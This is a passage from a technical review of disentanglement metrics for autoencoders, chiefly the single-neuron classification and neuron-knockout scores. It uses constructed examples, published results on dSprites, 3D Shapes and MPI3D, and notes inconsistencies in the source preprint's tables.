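
| Property predicted | Style vector | Content vector | Both | Guessing |
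|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 97.31% | 65.48% | 97.31% | 61.30% |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 83.15% | 52.30% | 83.15% | 50.82% |
| Tense of Amazon reviews | 92.50% | 64.40% | 92.50% | 52.30% |

Sha and Lukasiewicz reported these accuracies for their ordinary autoencoder but did not subtract them. Subtracting the content column from the column for both vectors gives a knockout score, though for a whole block of neurons rather than a single one. For sentiment on Yelp, for example, the drop is 31.8 points. Because their probe was linear, it could have missed an XOR-like trace of sentiment in the content vector.

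Mahon and colleagues say that this earlier work would have given an empty code a high score. That is true only of the accuracy from the wrong part. Both papers also reported the accuracy from the right part, which would have been visibly low for an empty code. Mahon and colleagues also describe the method loosely. They say that a multilayer probe predicts each of two factors from the neurons reserved for the other, but Sha and Lukasiewicz used a linear probe, and Mathieu and colleagues predicted only what the labels covered, not the remaining variation.

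The more important change is that knockout needs no reserved neurons. The matching step determines which neuron to remove, so the test also works on networks trained without labels, where nobody knows beforehand what any neuron represents. Knockout is also stricter, because removing a single neuron has to remove the factor. The test by Mathieu and colleagues would have given the same result however the identity was distributed across the 64 numbers in the face identity code.

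### Raw accuracy and the 75% example

SNC corrects for chance, but the NK formula takes the difference between raw accuracies. The published tables also use raw accuracies. If Mahon and colleagues had corrected the accuracies for chance, the failed PartedVAE run would show values near 0. Averaging the raw drops over factors and runs for the β-VAE on dSprites also reproduces their reported NK of 39.9.

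As a result, the highest possible NK depends on how many values a factor has. With K equally common values it is 1 − 1/K, which is 50 points for two colours, 67 for three shapes and 97 for 32 positions. On dSprites, a perfectly disentangled code would average only about 88 points. Dividing each drop by 1 − r, where r is again the accuracy expected by chance, puts the factors on the same scale.

In the preprint's appendix, Mahon and colleagues confuse the raw and chance-adjusted drops in accuracy when they return to codes A and B, in which neuron 1 predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. In code A, colour is matched to neuron 1, and removing this neuron lowers accuracy for colour from 75% to 50%. They call this drop of 0.25 chance-adjusted, but it is the raw drop. Adjusted accuracy falls by 0.5, from 0.5 to 0. Shape is matched to the noise neuron, and its drop is 0 on either scale.

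Their main text also says that both of their metrics rise from code A to code B, where neuron 2 predicts shape with 70% accuracy. The appendix correctly states that SNC rises but NK stays the same. Suppose the two neurons make their errors about shape independently. When they disagree, neuron 1 is more likely to be right, because its accuracy is 75% and neuron 2's is 70%. The best probe therefore always follows neuron 1, and its accuracy for shape is 75% with or without neuron 2. Neuron 2 does not help with colour either, since even knowing the shape perfectly would never change the best guess based on neuron 1.

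Continuing the calculation shows when NK begins to respond:

| Accuracy of neuron 2 for shape | Average SNC | NK for colour (raw) | NK for shape (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (code A) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% (code B) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

NK for shape stays at 0 until neuron 2 becomes more accurate than neuron 1. Until then, a probe does not need neuron 2, no matter how much neuron 2 has improved.

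Conversely, SNC can miss an improvement that NK detects. Suppose we repair the other fault in code B, so that neuron 1 no longer carries information about shape but still predicts colour with 75% accuracy. SNC remains 0.45 because each matched neuron is as accurate as before. But removing neuron 2 now reduces accuracy for shape from 70% to 50%, so NK for shape rises from 0 to 0.2.

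## How should the two scores be read when a factor is spread over several neurons?

A high SNC shows that the matched neuron is *sufficient* for predicting a factor, since a classifier can predict the factor from that neuron alone. A high NK shows that the neuron is *necessary*, since a probe does much worse without it. A neuron can have either property without the other, so neither score alone shows that a factor is axis-aligned.

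### Reading the two scores together

The table gives both scores for colour in seven constructed codes. The figures are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published results, and assume that blue and yellow are equally common and that every probe is optimal. NK is chance-adjusted here (the raw drop in accuracy divided by 0.5), so both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Code | SNC | NK | Full probe |
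|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: one neuron holds colour | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicated: two neurons each hold colour | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| XOR: two neurons determine colour only together | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Rotated: two neurons each mix colour with shape | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Unreliable: one neuron is right 75% of the time, the rest are noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Diffuse: 25 neurons are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors | 0.4 | 0.01 | 98% |
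| Noise | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Only the aligned code scores 1 on both tests, and with ideal probes no other way of storing colour could do so. An SNC of 1 means the matched neuron determines the colour. An NK of 1 means the best guess from all the other neurons is no better than chance. With two equally common colours, this happens only if those neurons contain no information about colour.

Mahon and colleagues suggest that NK may be more relevant to interpretability, where the aim is for only one neuron to encode a factor, and SNC more relevant to later tasks that use the code. But the XOR code would get a perfect score if it were judged by NK alone.

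Middling scores are harder to interpret. The rotated and unreliable codes have the same SNC and NK scores, but only the rotated code fully encodes colour. The full probe's accuracy distinguishes them, so researchers should report it alongside the two scores. Subtracting the matched neuron's accuracy from the full probe's accuracy shows how much the other neurons add, which is 25 points in the rotated code and nothing in the unreliable one.

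In the diffuse code, the best probe takes a majority vote. It gives the right colour 98.3% of the time with all 25 neurons and 97.9% of the time with any 24. Removing one neuron makes little difference because a single vote matters only when the others are almost evenly split. If the 25 neurons were exact copies of each other, SNC would still be 0.4 and NK would be 0, but the full probe would be right only 70% of the time.

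NK is therefore close to 0 for both the diffuse code and noise. SNC still separates them here, but it approaches 0 as the factor is spread over more and weaker neurons. With 10,001 neurons that are each right 51% of the time, SNC is only 0.02, which is easy to mistake for noise, even though the full probe could still reach about 98% accuracy.

### Factors that need two coordinates

Some factors, such as an object's rotation angle, don't fit well into one neuron. An object looks almost the same at 359° as at 1°, but a neuron that outputs the angle in degrees has to jump from one end of its range to the other between these angles. If the neuron's value changes smoothly instead, it must return to where it started after a full turn, so different angles share a value. Two neurons avoid both problems if one outputs the cosine of the angle and the other the sine, which places each angle at its own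 point on a circle.

Suppose the angle takes 40 equally spaced values, starting at 0°. The cosine is the same for 9° and 351°, for 18° and 342°, and so on, so it has only 21 different values. The best classifier with access to the cosine alone is right 21 times out of 40, or 52.5% of the time, and the same holds for the sine. After correction for chance, SNC is 0.51 and NK is 0.49. (Turning the circle by 1° would give every angle its own cosine, but the former pairs would differ by at most 0.035, so small variations between pictures could still confuse them.)

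These scores are almost the same as those of the rotated code, even though the sine and cosine neurons carry information only about the angle, while each neuron of the rotated code mixes two factors. MIG wouldn't distinguish the two codes either, because it would be 0 for both. The cosine neuron holds 4.4 of the 5.3 bits of information about the angle, but the sine neuron holds just as much, so there is no gap between them.

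Researchers who study *symmetry-based* disentanglement have run into this problem with trained models. They define disentanglement by how a code responds to changes in the scene. Moving an object sideways should affect one block of neurons and moving it vertically should affect another, but a block can have any number of neurons. In the linear version of the definition, each movement multiplies its block by a matrix, such as a rotation by a fixed angle.

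Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, tested this on Flatland, a world in which a disc moves in steps. When the disc reaches an edge, it reappears on the opposite side, so each of its two coordinates is cyclic, like an angle. They compared ordinary autoencoders with ForwardVAE, which learns a matrix for each movement from labelled examples. All the models had four neurons, two for each coordinate.

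*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) reports a similar comparison on Square, a set of pictures with two cyclic factors of 64 values each. Its model, LSBD-VAE, learns from pairs of pictures with a known transformation between them. The paper also introduces a score that undoes the known transformations in the code and measures the scatter that remains. LSBD-VAE scored 0.000 when every picture belonged to a labelled pair, compared with 0.732 for the β-VAE.

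| Model and pictures | MIG | SAP | DCI disentanglement | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForwardVAE, Flatland | 0.021 | 0.301 | 0.960 | 0.977 |
| β-VAE, Flatland | 0.087 | 0.620 | 0.221 | 0.698 |
| LSBD-VAE, Square | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.380 | 0.999 |
| β-VAE, Square | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.642 |

On Flatland, MIG and SAP favour the β-VAE, and on Square they barely distinguish the models. Both papers explain this by the fact that the two scores are higher when a factor is in a single neuron. Modularity doesn't depend on that, and it is close to perfect for both symmetry-based models. The paper instead attributes the low DCI score for LSBD-VAE to DCI's decision trees, which predict cyclic factors poorly and so assign importance to too many neurons.

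One-to-one matching causes the same problem. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built codes that store each factor in several neurons, for example as a sine and a cosine. The average correlation between each factor and its matched neuron fell from about 0.85 with twice as many neurons as factors to about 0.65 with ten times as many, although every factor was still fully recoverable.

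DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 in that experiment, but Joshi and colleagues also found that it gives some bad codes higher scores when they have more neurons. For codes that mix all the factors linearly, it rose from about 0.42 with one and a half times as many neurons as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many.

### Testing groups of neurons

One way to extend SNC is to train a probe on the k best neurons and increase k until accuracy stops improving. Researchers also use such probes on language models. For colour, the probe needs one neuron with the aligned code and two with the rotated and XOR codes. With the diffuse code, its accuracy rises slowly, from 70% with one neuron to 84% with five, 90% with nine and 95% with fifteen.

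The best group is hard to find. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs but about 75 million groups of five, and an exhaustive search would train a probe on each group. Starting with the best single neuron and repeatedly adding whichever neuron helps most takes only 490 probes for a group of five. However, this method can overlook an XOR pair, because neither neuron improves the prediction until the other is present.

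Testing a proposed group of neurons takes little computation, however large the group is. A probe trained on the group alone tests whether the group is sufficient, and a probe trained on all the other neurons tests whether it is necessary. Searching for the group takes much more computation, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Mahon and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to prefer one neuron per factor, but no search is needed if the model's design already reserves a block of neurons for each factor.

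Knocking out a whole group also corrects scores that are too low under single-neuron knockout. In the duplicated code, removing both copies lowers the accuracy for colour to 50%, so NK for the pair is 1. The same correction applies when a code represents an angle by its sine and cosine. Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues (2023) warn in *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice* that DCI and MIG scores can be too high, because one can still recover a factor from an altered representation.

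Removing every neuron, though, would give any informative code the highest possible group knockout score, so the group removed for one factor should carry no information about the others. The sine and cosine pair meets this condition, but the two neurons of the rotated code don't, because removing them removes information about shape as well as colour.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, avoid the search by forming groups from correlations. Their *niche impurity score* (NIS) is for networks that represent human-understandable concepts, which play the same role as factors here. For a factor g and a threshold β between 0 and 1, the *niche* is the set of neurons whose correlation with g, ignoring its sign, is greater than β. The score is calculated as follows:

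1. Hide the neurons in the niche from a classifier and measure how well it predicts g from the rest. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.
2. Average the AUC over all factors.
3. Repeat this for thresholds from 0 to 1 and take the area under the resulting curve.

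(The formal definition has the classifier's inputs the wrong way round, since it hides the neurons outside the niche. The accompanying explanation only makes sense if one hides those inside.)

A score near 1 means information about each factor is spread over many neurons that seem unrelated to it, and a score near 0.5 means the neurons outside the niches are uninformative. In the rotated code, both neurons have a correlation of 0.71 with colour. They are inside the niche for colour at thresholds below 0.71, where the AUC is 0.5, and outside it at higher thresholds, where the AUC is 1. The score is therefore 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 1, or about 0.65. By the same calculation, the diffuse code would score about 0.8 and the XOR code 1.

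The aligned and duplicated codes would both score 0.5, because an exact copy always belongs to the same niche as the original. Exact copies therefore lower NK but not NIS. Noise would also score 0.5, so, as with NK, the full probe's accuracy is needed to rule out a code that carries no information about the factor. NIS could also miss redundancy when a factor is encoded both by its own neuron and by the XOR of two others. As defined, NIS is computed by hiding inputs from an existing classifier, which may have learned to use only the direct neuron.

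Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested NIS on two artificial codes for five yes-or-no concepts. In the pure code, each neuron was close to 1 or 0, depending on its own concept. In the impure code, the neuron's exact value near 1 or 0 also encoded the other four concepts. MIG was nearly perfect for both codes, while NIS rose from 66% for the pure code to 72% for the impure one. The pure code probably scored above 50% because the concepts were correlated, so neurons outside a concept's niche could partly predict it.

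On variants of dSprites and 3D Shapes, autoencoders designed for disentanglement had higher NIS values than networks trained with a label for each concept. The neurons outside a concept's niche often predicted that concept well together, even when no single one of them did.

### Should every factor have exactly one neuron?

The main argument for the strong sense of disentanglement is that it makes codes easy to interpret. If one neuron encodes size, a researcher can vary that neuron in a latent traversal and see the object grow. Mahon and colleagues add that it is unclear how to measure weak disentanglement, and they doubt that it has much advantage over an entangled code.

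Both objections seem too strong. Modularity scores and the niche impurity score already measure aspects of the weak sense, if imperfectly. A code with separate blocks is also useful in practice, because one can change colour without affecting shape.

Latent traversal also works with blocks of neurons. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* kept the neurons for an object's identity fixed and moved the two rotation neurons around a circle, and the decoder showed a fairly consistent object from different angles. Varying only one of the two would have moved the code off the circle, to points the decoder wasn't trained on. This method requires knowing which neurons belong together, which LSBD-VAE provides by design but an ordinary autoencoder doesn't.

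Giving each factor its own neuron doesn't guarantee reliable control either, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found with two concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts a set of labelled concepts, one per neuron, and then computes its final answer from those neurons alone, so a person can correct a mistaken concept. Correcting randomly chosen concepts made answers more accurate in the model that stored concepts as probabilities but less accurate in the one that stored them as unbounded numbers, although the two had been about equally accurate before. The second model's neurons contained more information about other concepts, which the corrections presumably overwrote.

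One argument against the strong sense is that it makes a code fragile. If a single neuron encodes colour, losing that neuron means losing colour. A high NK is in effect a measure of this fragility. Mahon and colleagues themselves note that fault tolerance was one of the original arguments for distributed representations, that the brain tolerates faults well, and that disentanglement may therefore not always be desirable.

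But a code can tolerate faults without mixing factors. Suppose every neuron has a 10% chance of failing, and the probe adapts to those that remain. The aligned code then averages 95% accuracy for colour, and the diffuse code about 98%. Three exact copies of the colour neuron would average 99.95%, because colour is lost only if all three fail. Each copy still carries only colour, so the code is disentangled in the weak sense. Fault tolerance therefore conflicts with a high NK for single neurons, but not with giving each factor its own block of neurons.

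*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* explains why a network might develop such blocks. The paper assumes that neurons can't have negative activity and that the network minimises energy, defined as the average squared activity. Suppose two independent factors each range from −a to a. A neuron that adds 0.8 times one factor to −0.6 times the other varies as much as a neuron that carries only one of them, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But the mixed neuron uses more energy, because it needs a baseline of 1.4a to avoid negative activity, while the single-factor neuron needs only a.

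This favours neurons that each carry only one factor, but it doesn't limit the number of neurons per factor. Replacing a neuron with four copies, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged because 4 × ½ × ½ = 1, and the energy unchanged because 4 × (½)² = 1. The paper notes that training may still favour fewer neurons, since there are then fewer weights to align.

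Formal definitions such as the symmetry-based one also allow a factor to be spread over several neurons. Mahon and colleagues reply that the papers proposing such definitions still use examples with one neuron per factor and discuss the benefits in those terms. Their point doesn't apply to ForwardVAE or LSBD-VAE, which use two neurons for each cyclic factor because a single neuron can't represent it continuously.

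Defenders of the strong sense could split an angle into two factors, its sine and cosine, so that each can have its own neuron and score perfectly. Datasets already split location into horizontal and vertical position. But splitting an angle this way depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. A network's two neurons might encode the sine and cosine of the angle measured from 30° instead of 0°. The network would then get a lower SNC score, even though it represents the angle just as well. For factors like angle, it makes more sense to apply both tests to the pair of neurons. A factor such as size, which has a natural order and two distinct ends, can reasonably be expected to fit into one neuron.

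## What did the tests find in models trained to disentangle?

Mahon and colleagues applied both tests to autoencoders designed for disentanglement and found that few factors were close to being aligned with a single neuron. Classifiers that used only the matched neuron were usually much less accurate than those that used the whole code, and removing that neuron from the code often reduced accuracy only slightly.

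They trained each model five times on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE use no labels. PartedVAE adds a penalty on the Bhattacharyya distance (a measure of how little two distributions overlap) between the code and a multivariate bell curve. They trained PartedVAE both without labels and with some. WeakDE uses a few labelled examples to estimate a target distribution for each factor, then pushes the codes towards it with adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to tell the codes from the target.

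The table gives percentages averaged over factors and runs. SNC is adjusted for chance, but the other columns use raw accuracy. Every SNC figure for 3D Shapes and MPI3D is about two to six points higher than the preprint's detailed results imply. Asterisks mark figures that have other conflicts or are based on doubtful entries.

| Images | Model | SNC | Linear probe | Full probe | NK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
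| dSprites | β-VAE | 24.8 | 46.2 | 89.4 | 39.9 |
| | β-TCVAE | 41.3 | 49.5 | 86.2 | 31.3 |
| | FactorVAE | 15.1 | 30.8 | 77.1 | 32.9 |
| | PartedVAE | 16.1 | 36.0 | 70.7 | 34.9 |
| | PartedVAE, some labels | 19.0 | 26.3 | 48.5 | 14.5 |
| | WeakDE | 5.8 | 28.6 | 99.8* | 5.9* |
| 3D Shapes | β-VAE | 19.9 | 79.0 | 99.8 | 8.0 |
| | β-TCVAE | 20.1 | 76.3 | 99.9 | 8.1 |
| | FactorVAE | 16.9 | 65.2 | 98.1 | 16.8 |
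| | PartedVAE | 43.8* | 70.8 | 96.2 | 60.2* |
| | PartedVAE, some labels | 68.3 | 65.4 | 88.9 | 41.8 |
| | WeakDE | 15.4 | 73.3 | 99.8 | 2.5 |
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 32.6 | 51.3 | 91.3 | 19.8 |
| | β-TCVAE | 35.2 | 52.1 | 83.5* | 17.8* |
| | FactorVAE | 27.5 | 46.9 | 88.6 | 23.2 |
| | PartedVAE | 35.1 | 49.4 | 65.5 | 9.5 |
| | PartedVAE, some labels | 23.9 | 43.0 | 60.6 | 3.3 |
| | WeakDE | 17.1 | 46.2 | 83.4 | 6.0 |

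No model scores best on all three image sets. PartedVAE trained with some labels has by far the highest SNC on 3D Shapes, but it scores below β-VAE on the other two. WeakDE has the lowest SNC on all three, even though it also uses labels. Valenti and Bacciu designed it to learn what they call weakly disentangled representations, so its low scores don't necessarily mean that it failed to do what they intended.

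The two tests can also rank models in opposite orders. On dSprites, β-TCVAE has a much higher SNC than β-VAE but a lower NK. We can't tell why from the averages, because they combine factors that the same network encodes very differently.

### Individual factors

The preprint's appendix reports each run and factor separately. It doesn't define the label "NK1", but the NK1 figures must be accuracies after knockout, because subtracting them from the full probe's accuracies gives the published NK for most models. The examples below come from first runs and use raw accuracy in per cent.

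| Model and factor | Matched neuron alone | All neurons | All but the matched one | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dSprites* | | | | |
| β-VAE, horizontal position | 40.8 | 89.6 | 17.6 | 3.1 |
| β-VAE, shape | 52.2 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 33.3 |
| β-TCVAE, horizontal position | 76.9 | 80.7 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| *3D Shapes* | | | | |
| β-VAE, floor colour | 20.2 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 10.0 |
| PartedVAE, orientation | 99.5 | 99.1 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
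| PartedVAE with some labels, floor colour | 90.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| PartedVAE with some labels, wall colour | 99.8 | 99.3 | 15.7 | 10.0 |

In the β-VAE, the matched neuron predicts horizontal position better than shape after correction for chance, with scores of 39 and 28. Without the correction, it appears to predict shape better, but only because shape is easier to guess. Removing the neuron hardly affected the probe's accuracy on shape in any of the five runs, and in one run accuracy rose slightly.

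The matched neuron is necessary for position but not sufficient, at least when it is read with bins. A slight rotation of the code would be enough to cause this. Suppose the neuron's value is the horizontal position plus a small fraction t of the vertical position, with both numbered from 0 to 31. Bins one step wide then give the right answer for about 1/(32t) of the pictures. An accuracy of 41% requires a t of only 0.08, which is a rotation of about 4° if both position neurons use the same scale. Badly placed bins could have the same effect, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

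The position neurons of the β-TCVAE came much closer to alignment. In its first run, the matched neuron was within four points of the full probe for horizontal position, and it reached 75.0% against 79.3% for vertical position. Under the tilt model, 77% would correspond to a rotation of about 2°, so a large difference in SNC may reflect a small difference in angle. Alignment also varied between runs. In the fifth run, the matched neuron identified vertical position in only 51.6% of pictures, while the full probe reached 87.1%.

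These position neurons also explain why the β-TCVAE has the lower NK. Its full probe is less accurate for position than the β-VAE's, and more information about position remains after the matched neuron is removed. For horizontal position, removing that neuron lowers the probe's accuracy by an average of 54 points over the five runs for the β-TCVAE and 72 for the β-VAE.

For size on dSprites, the test results varied widely between β-VAE runs, even though the full probe's accuracy was about 99% in every run. In three runs, the matched neuron predicted size with about 45% accuracy, and removing it reduced the probe's accuracy to between 48% and 49%. In the other two, the neuron's accuracy was only 31% to 33%, and the probe's accuracy after removal was still 75% and 80%.

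The β-VAE's average NK on 3D Shapes is only 8.0, mostly because the average drops for the three colours and shape are all below 3 points. Orientation has an average drop of 34 points and contributes about 70% of the total, so the 8.0 average overstates how much most factors depend on their matched neurons.

PartedVAE produced some much cleaner results. In the first run without labels, one neuron predicted orientation as well as the whole code did, and the remaining neurons were barely better than guessing, which is almost exactly what one would expect of an aligned factor. The version trained with some labels shows why both tests are needed. In its first run, one neuron predicted floor colour with 90% accuracy and another predicted wall colour with almost 100% accuracy, so both factors had high SNC scores. But removing the floor neuron made no difference to accuracy on floor colour, while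 removing the wall neuron reduced accuracy on wall colour to 15.7%, which shows that only wall colour was largely confined to one neuron.

### Does a better full probe show that the code is distributed?

Mahon and colleagues infer from the gap in accuracy between SNC and the full probe that most factors have a distributed, nonlinear code. They accept that the full probe is a more powerful classifier, but argue that this would improve its accuracy on new pictures only if its input contained relevant information. That is true, but the gap may arise because SNC's bins miss information that is in the matched neuron.

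The averages also exaggerate the gap because they compare chance-adjusted SNC with raw probe accuracy. For the β-VAE on dSprites, single-neuron accuracy is 24.8% after adjusting for chance and 33.5% before. The raw figure is still far below the full probe's 89.4%, so the different scales explain only a small part of the gap.

The linear probe also doesn't reliably separate linear from nonlinear codes here. In the first β-TCVAE run on dSprites, the matched neuron alone predicted horizontal position with 76.9% accuracy, but a linear probe on all the neurons, including that one, reached only 47.6%.

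A linear probe should be able to do at least as well as the bins. In the standard design, it scores each of the 32 positions with a weighted sum of the neurons' values plus a constant, and predicts the position with the highest score. If it uses only the matched neuron, each score is a straight-line function of that neuron's value. Lines with different slopes can each be highest over a different range of values, so the probe can divide the neuron's values into 32 intervals, as the bins do.

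The linear probe's poor result is therefore probably due to its training, which lasted 75 passes through the data at a fixed learning rate. Separating neighbouring positions sharply requires large weights, which can take a long time to learn. So the full probe's advantage over the linear probe on position is weak evidence that the code for position is nonlinear.

On 3D Shapes, the linear probe does much better than the matched neuron. In the β-VAE, classifiers that use only the neurons matched to the three colours are right about 20% of the time, while the linear probe is right about 99% of the time. The linear probe has no hidden layer, so the gap can't be due to the extra power that a hidden layer gives the full probe. A linear probe on one neuron can only divide that neuron's axis into intervals, so the gap must come from the other neurons or from badly placed bins.

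Knockout provides better evidence because the probes with and without the matched neuron have the same design. For floor colour, the probe without the matched neuron still reaches 98.9%, so the other neurons contain almost all the information. The experiment didn't include a 256-unit probe on the matched neuron alone, so it's unclear whether that neuron contains all of it too.

The 98.9% accuracy observed after knockout means that the code represents colour redundantly, either with more than one sine and cosine pair or in some other way. Hue is cyclic, like an angle, so two neurons could encode it as a sine and a cosine. With ten evenly spaced hues, however, the cosine neuron alone could identify at most 60% and the sine neuron 50%, so if the code contained only that pair, removing either neuron would leave an accuracy of at most 60%.

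The inference by Mahon and colleagues is therefore well supported for colour on 3D Shapes and shape on dSprites, where knockout shows that the remaining neurons are enough to predict the factor. It is less secure for position in the β-VAE. Removing the neuron causes a large drop in accuracy, so the others can't replace it, but its low SNC could be due to a small tilt, poorly chosen bins or a more complicated joint code.

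### Errors in the published figures

Several entries in the preprint's tables are inconsistent. The average table gives the full probe an accuracy of 99.8% for WeakDE on dSprites, but the five detailed runs average 80.2%, and another summary table gives 79.0%. The 99.8% is probably a copying error, because it and the spread beside it match the entry for the β-VAE on 3D Shapes. The detailed results give WeakDE an NK of about 8.6, compared with the published 5.9, but both figures are low.

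An error in the appendix lowers the β-TCVAE's published NK score on MPI3D. In two of its five runs, the neuron matched to background colour predicted it with 99.99% accuracy, and removing that neuron reduced accuracy to about 35%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Background colour was therefore almost perfectly aligned with a single neuron in these runs. But the appendix lists the full probe's accuracy as 0, which can't be right because a linear probe on the same neurons scored 100%. The published averages include both zeros, and replacing them with 100% raises NK from 17.8 to about 23.5, slightly above FactorVAE's 23.2. In the other three runs, the matched neuron was only about 56% accurate, although the training method was the same.

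The most consequential problem is in the results for PartedVAE without labels on 3D Shapes. In one run, all six single-neuron accuracies exactly match a row in the dSprites table. Another run also looks as if it came from dSprites, with accuracies of 7.5% for floor colour and 6.7% for wall colour, below the 10% expected from guessing. Excluding both runs would raise the average SNC to about 63, close to the 66 calculated the same way for the version with some labels. The apparent benefit of labels may therefore be mostly due to a clerical error.

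The same model's NK of 60.2 comes from only three distinct sets of knockout accuracies, because two of the five runs repeat figures from others. But accuracy on orientation falls to 7–10% in all three, so orientation's strong dependence on one neuron doesn't come from a single unusual run. These errors also don't affect the low NK of the β-VAE on 3D Shapes, because its detailed figures reproduce the published average and contain no repeated rows. For SNC, adjusting the β-VAE's detailed accuracies for chance, factor by factor, gives about 15.6 instead of the published 19.9, but both are low.

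### A similar test on synthetic speech

Zhang and colleagues found hidden copies of a factor with a related method that they call *latent decimation*. They used diSpeech, a set of artificial vowels with five factors that each take 15 values. Three of the factors are formants, the resonant frequencies that distinguish vowels. The other two are pitch and the rate at which it fades.

Of the many models tried, a β-TCVAE with eight neurons performed best, and the detailed results are for that model. DCI, using boosted decision trees, suggested that each formant depended almost entirely on one neuron. Latent traversals seemed to confirm this, since each formant changed only when its own neuron was varied. Pitch and its rate of fading were poorly represented and had no clear neuron of their own.

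Mutual information gave a less tidy picture. The last two columns below express it as a percentage of the formant's total uncertainty.

| Formant | Main neuron's share of DCI importance | Main neuron's mutual information | Sum over all eight neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 99% | 79% | 111% |
| F2 | 100% | 84% | 106% |
| F3 | 98% | 74% | 94% |

Each sum is the total of the published figures for the individual neurons. The whole code can't contain more than 100% of the information about a formant, so a sum above 100% implies that some of the information is in more than one neuron, unless the estimates are too high.

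To test the DCI result, Zhang and colleagues removed the most important neuron for a factor and trained a new predictor on the other seven. They recalculated the importances and repeated this until one neuron was left. The factors remained predictable with what the paper calls "decent accuracy". If F1 had been confined to the neuron with 99% of the importance, accuracy would have collapsed after the first removal. The paper plots R² after each removal but doesn't print the values, so the loss is hard to compare with the NK results for images.

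The order of importance also changed as neurons were removed. Neuron 7 was the second most important for F1 at the start, but didn't become the most important until five steps later. As in the earlier XOR example, a predictor with access to one very good neuron can do without other sources of the same information, and the decoder may not use them either. A clean latent traversal therefore shows which neuron the decoder uses for a factor, but doesn't show that the other neurons lack information about that factor.

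The first step of decimation resembles NK, since both retrain the predictor after removing a neuron. But decimation selects the neuron for each factor separately, without one-to-one matching, and measures the drop in R² instead of classification accuracy. Removing more neurons after the first also shows how far the redundancy extends, which a single knockout can't do.

Zhang and colleagues responded by replacing the importances in DCI with mutual information, and called the result MIDCI. Across several models with 8, 16 or 32 neurons, MIDCI's ranking of neurons matched the order of decimation more closely than DCI's did. They report broadly similar results on image sets, except that DCI did better for complex factors such as rotation. But MIDCI measures each neuron's information separately, so it would miss an XOR code that decimation with a suitable predictor could detect.

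### Later use

*α-TCVAE* (2024) evaluates image models with SNC and NK alongside DCI and MIG. It says SNC and NK measure a slightly stronger notion of disentanglement than DCI does, because each factor should be represented by a single neuron. Mahon is also an author of this paper, so it isn't an independent test of the method.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* reports a related pattern in language models without using either score. It examined concepts such as sentiment and tense in features extracted by methods including sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity using many rarely active features. Most features were sensitive to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. This pattern resembles weak disentanglement, which knocking out one feature at a time could easily miss.

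No independent replication of the 2023–24 SNC and NK results appears to have been published. A replication could show which of the inconsistent entries for PartedVAE are correct.

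## Do the scores predict how well a model recognises new combinations?

A disentangled code should help a model recognise combinations of properties it has never seen together, an ability called *compositional generalisation*. Suppose the training pictures show blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares, but no yellow circles. If one neuron encodes colour and another encodes shape, a yellow circle gives each neuron a familiar value, so one probe can classify the colour as yellow and another can classify the shape as a circle. Mahon and colleagues used this ability as a practical check on SNC and NK.

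Suppose a third of the training pictures are yellow and a third show circles, but none show both. A model that has learned the frequencies of whole combinations gives yellow circles a probability of 0, whereas a model that has learned colour and shape separately gives them 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9.

The argument doesn't require each factor to have its own neuron. In the diagonal code from earlier, the neurons are colour plus shape and colour minus shape. The three training pictures have the codes (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the only linear rule that gives the right colours (0, 0 and 1) is half the sum of the neurons. The yellow circle has the code (2, 0), so the rule correctly gives 1. In the XOR code, the only linear rule that fits is the first neuron minus the second. It gives −1 for the yellow circle, which wrongly classifies it as blue. So a code can have an SNC of only 0.5 and still pass,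 as long as each factor varies along some straight line.

### Withholding one size and shape

Mahon and colleagues tested only combinations of size and shape:

1. Choose one size and one shape at random.
2. Put every picture that has both into the test set, and all the others into the training set.
3. Train the autoencoder on the training set.
4. Freeze it and compute the codes of all the pictures.
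5. Train a full probe on the codes of the training pictures, and test it on the withheld ones.

The joint score counts a picture as correct only if the probe gets both size and shape right. The experiment covered five pairs on dSprites, eight on 3D Shapes and six on MPI3D. Each pair needs newly trained autoencoders, so even this limited experiment took several hundred. A score that predicted the result from ordinary training would save a lot of computation.

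The three image sets pose different problems. In 3D Shapes, a shape withheld at one size appears in training at the seven others. MPI3D has only two sizes, so a shape withheld at one size always has the other size in training. A probe that learns this rule gets every withheld picture wrong.

### How far accuracy falls

The table gives joint scores in per cent, adjusted for chance. The last column is for a linear probe. Asterisks mark scores that conflict with other figures in the same table of the preprint.

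| Model | dSprites | MPI3D | 3D Shapes | 3D Shapes, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.00 | 2.34 | 14.75 | 0.00 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.73 | 0.77 |
| FactorVAE | 0.86 | 0.00 | 6.36 | 0.00 |
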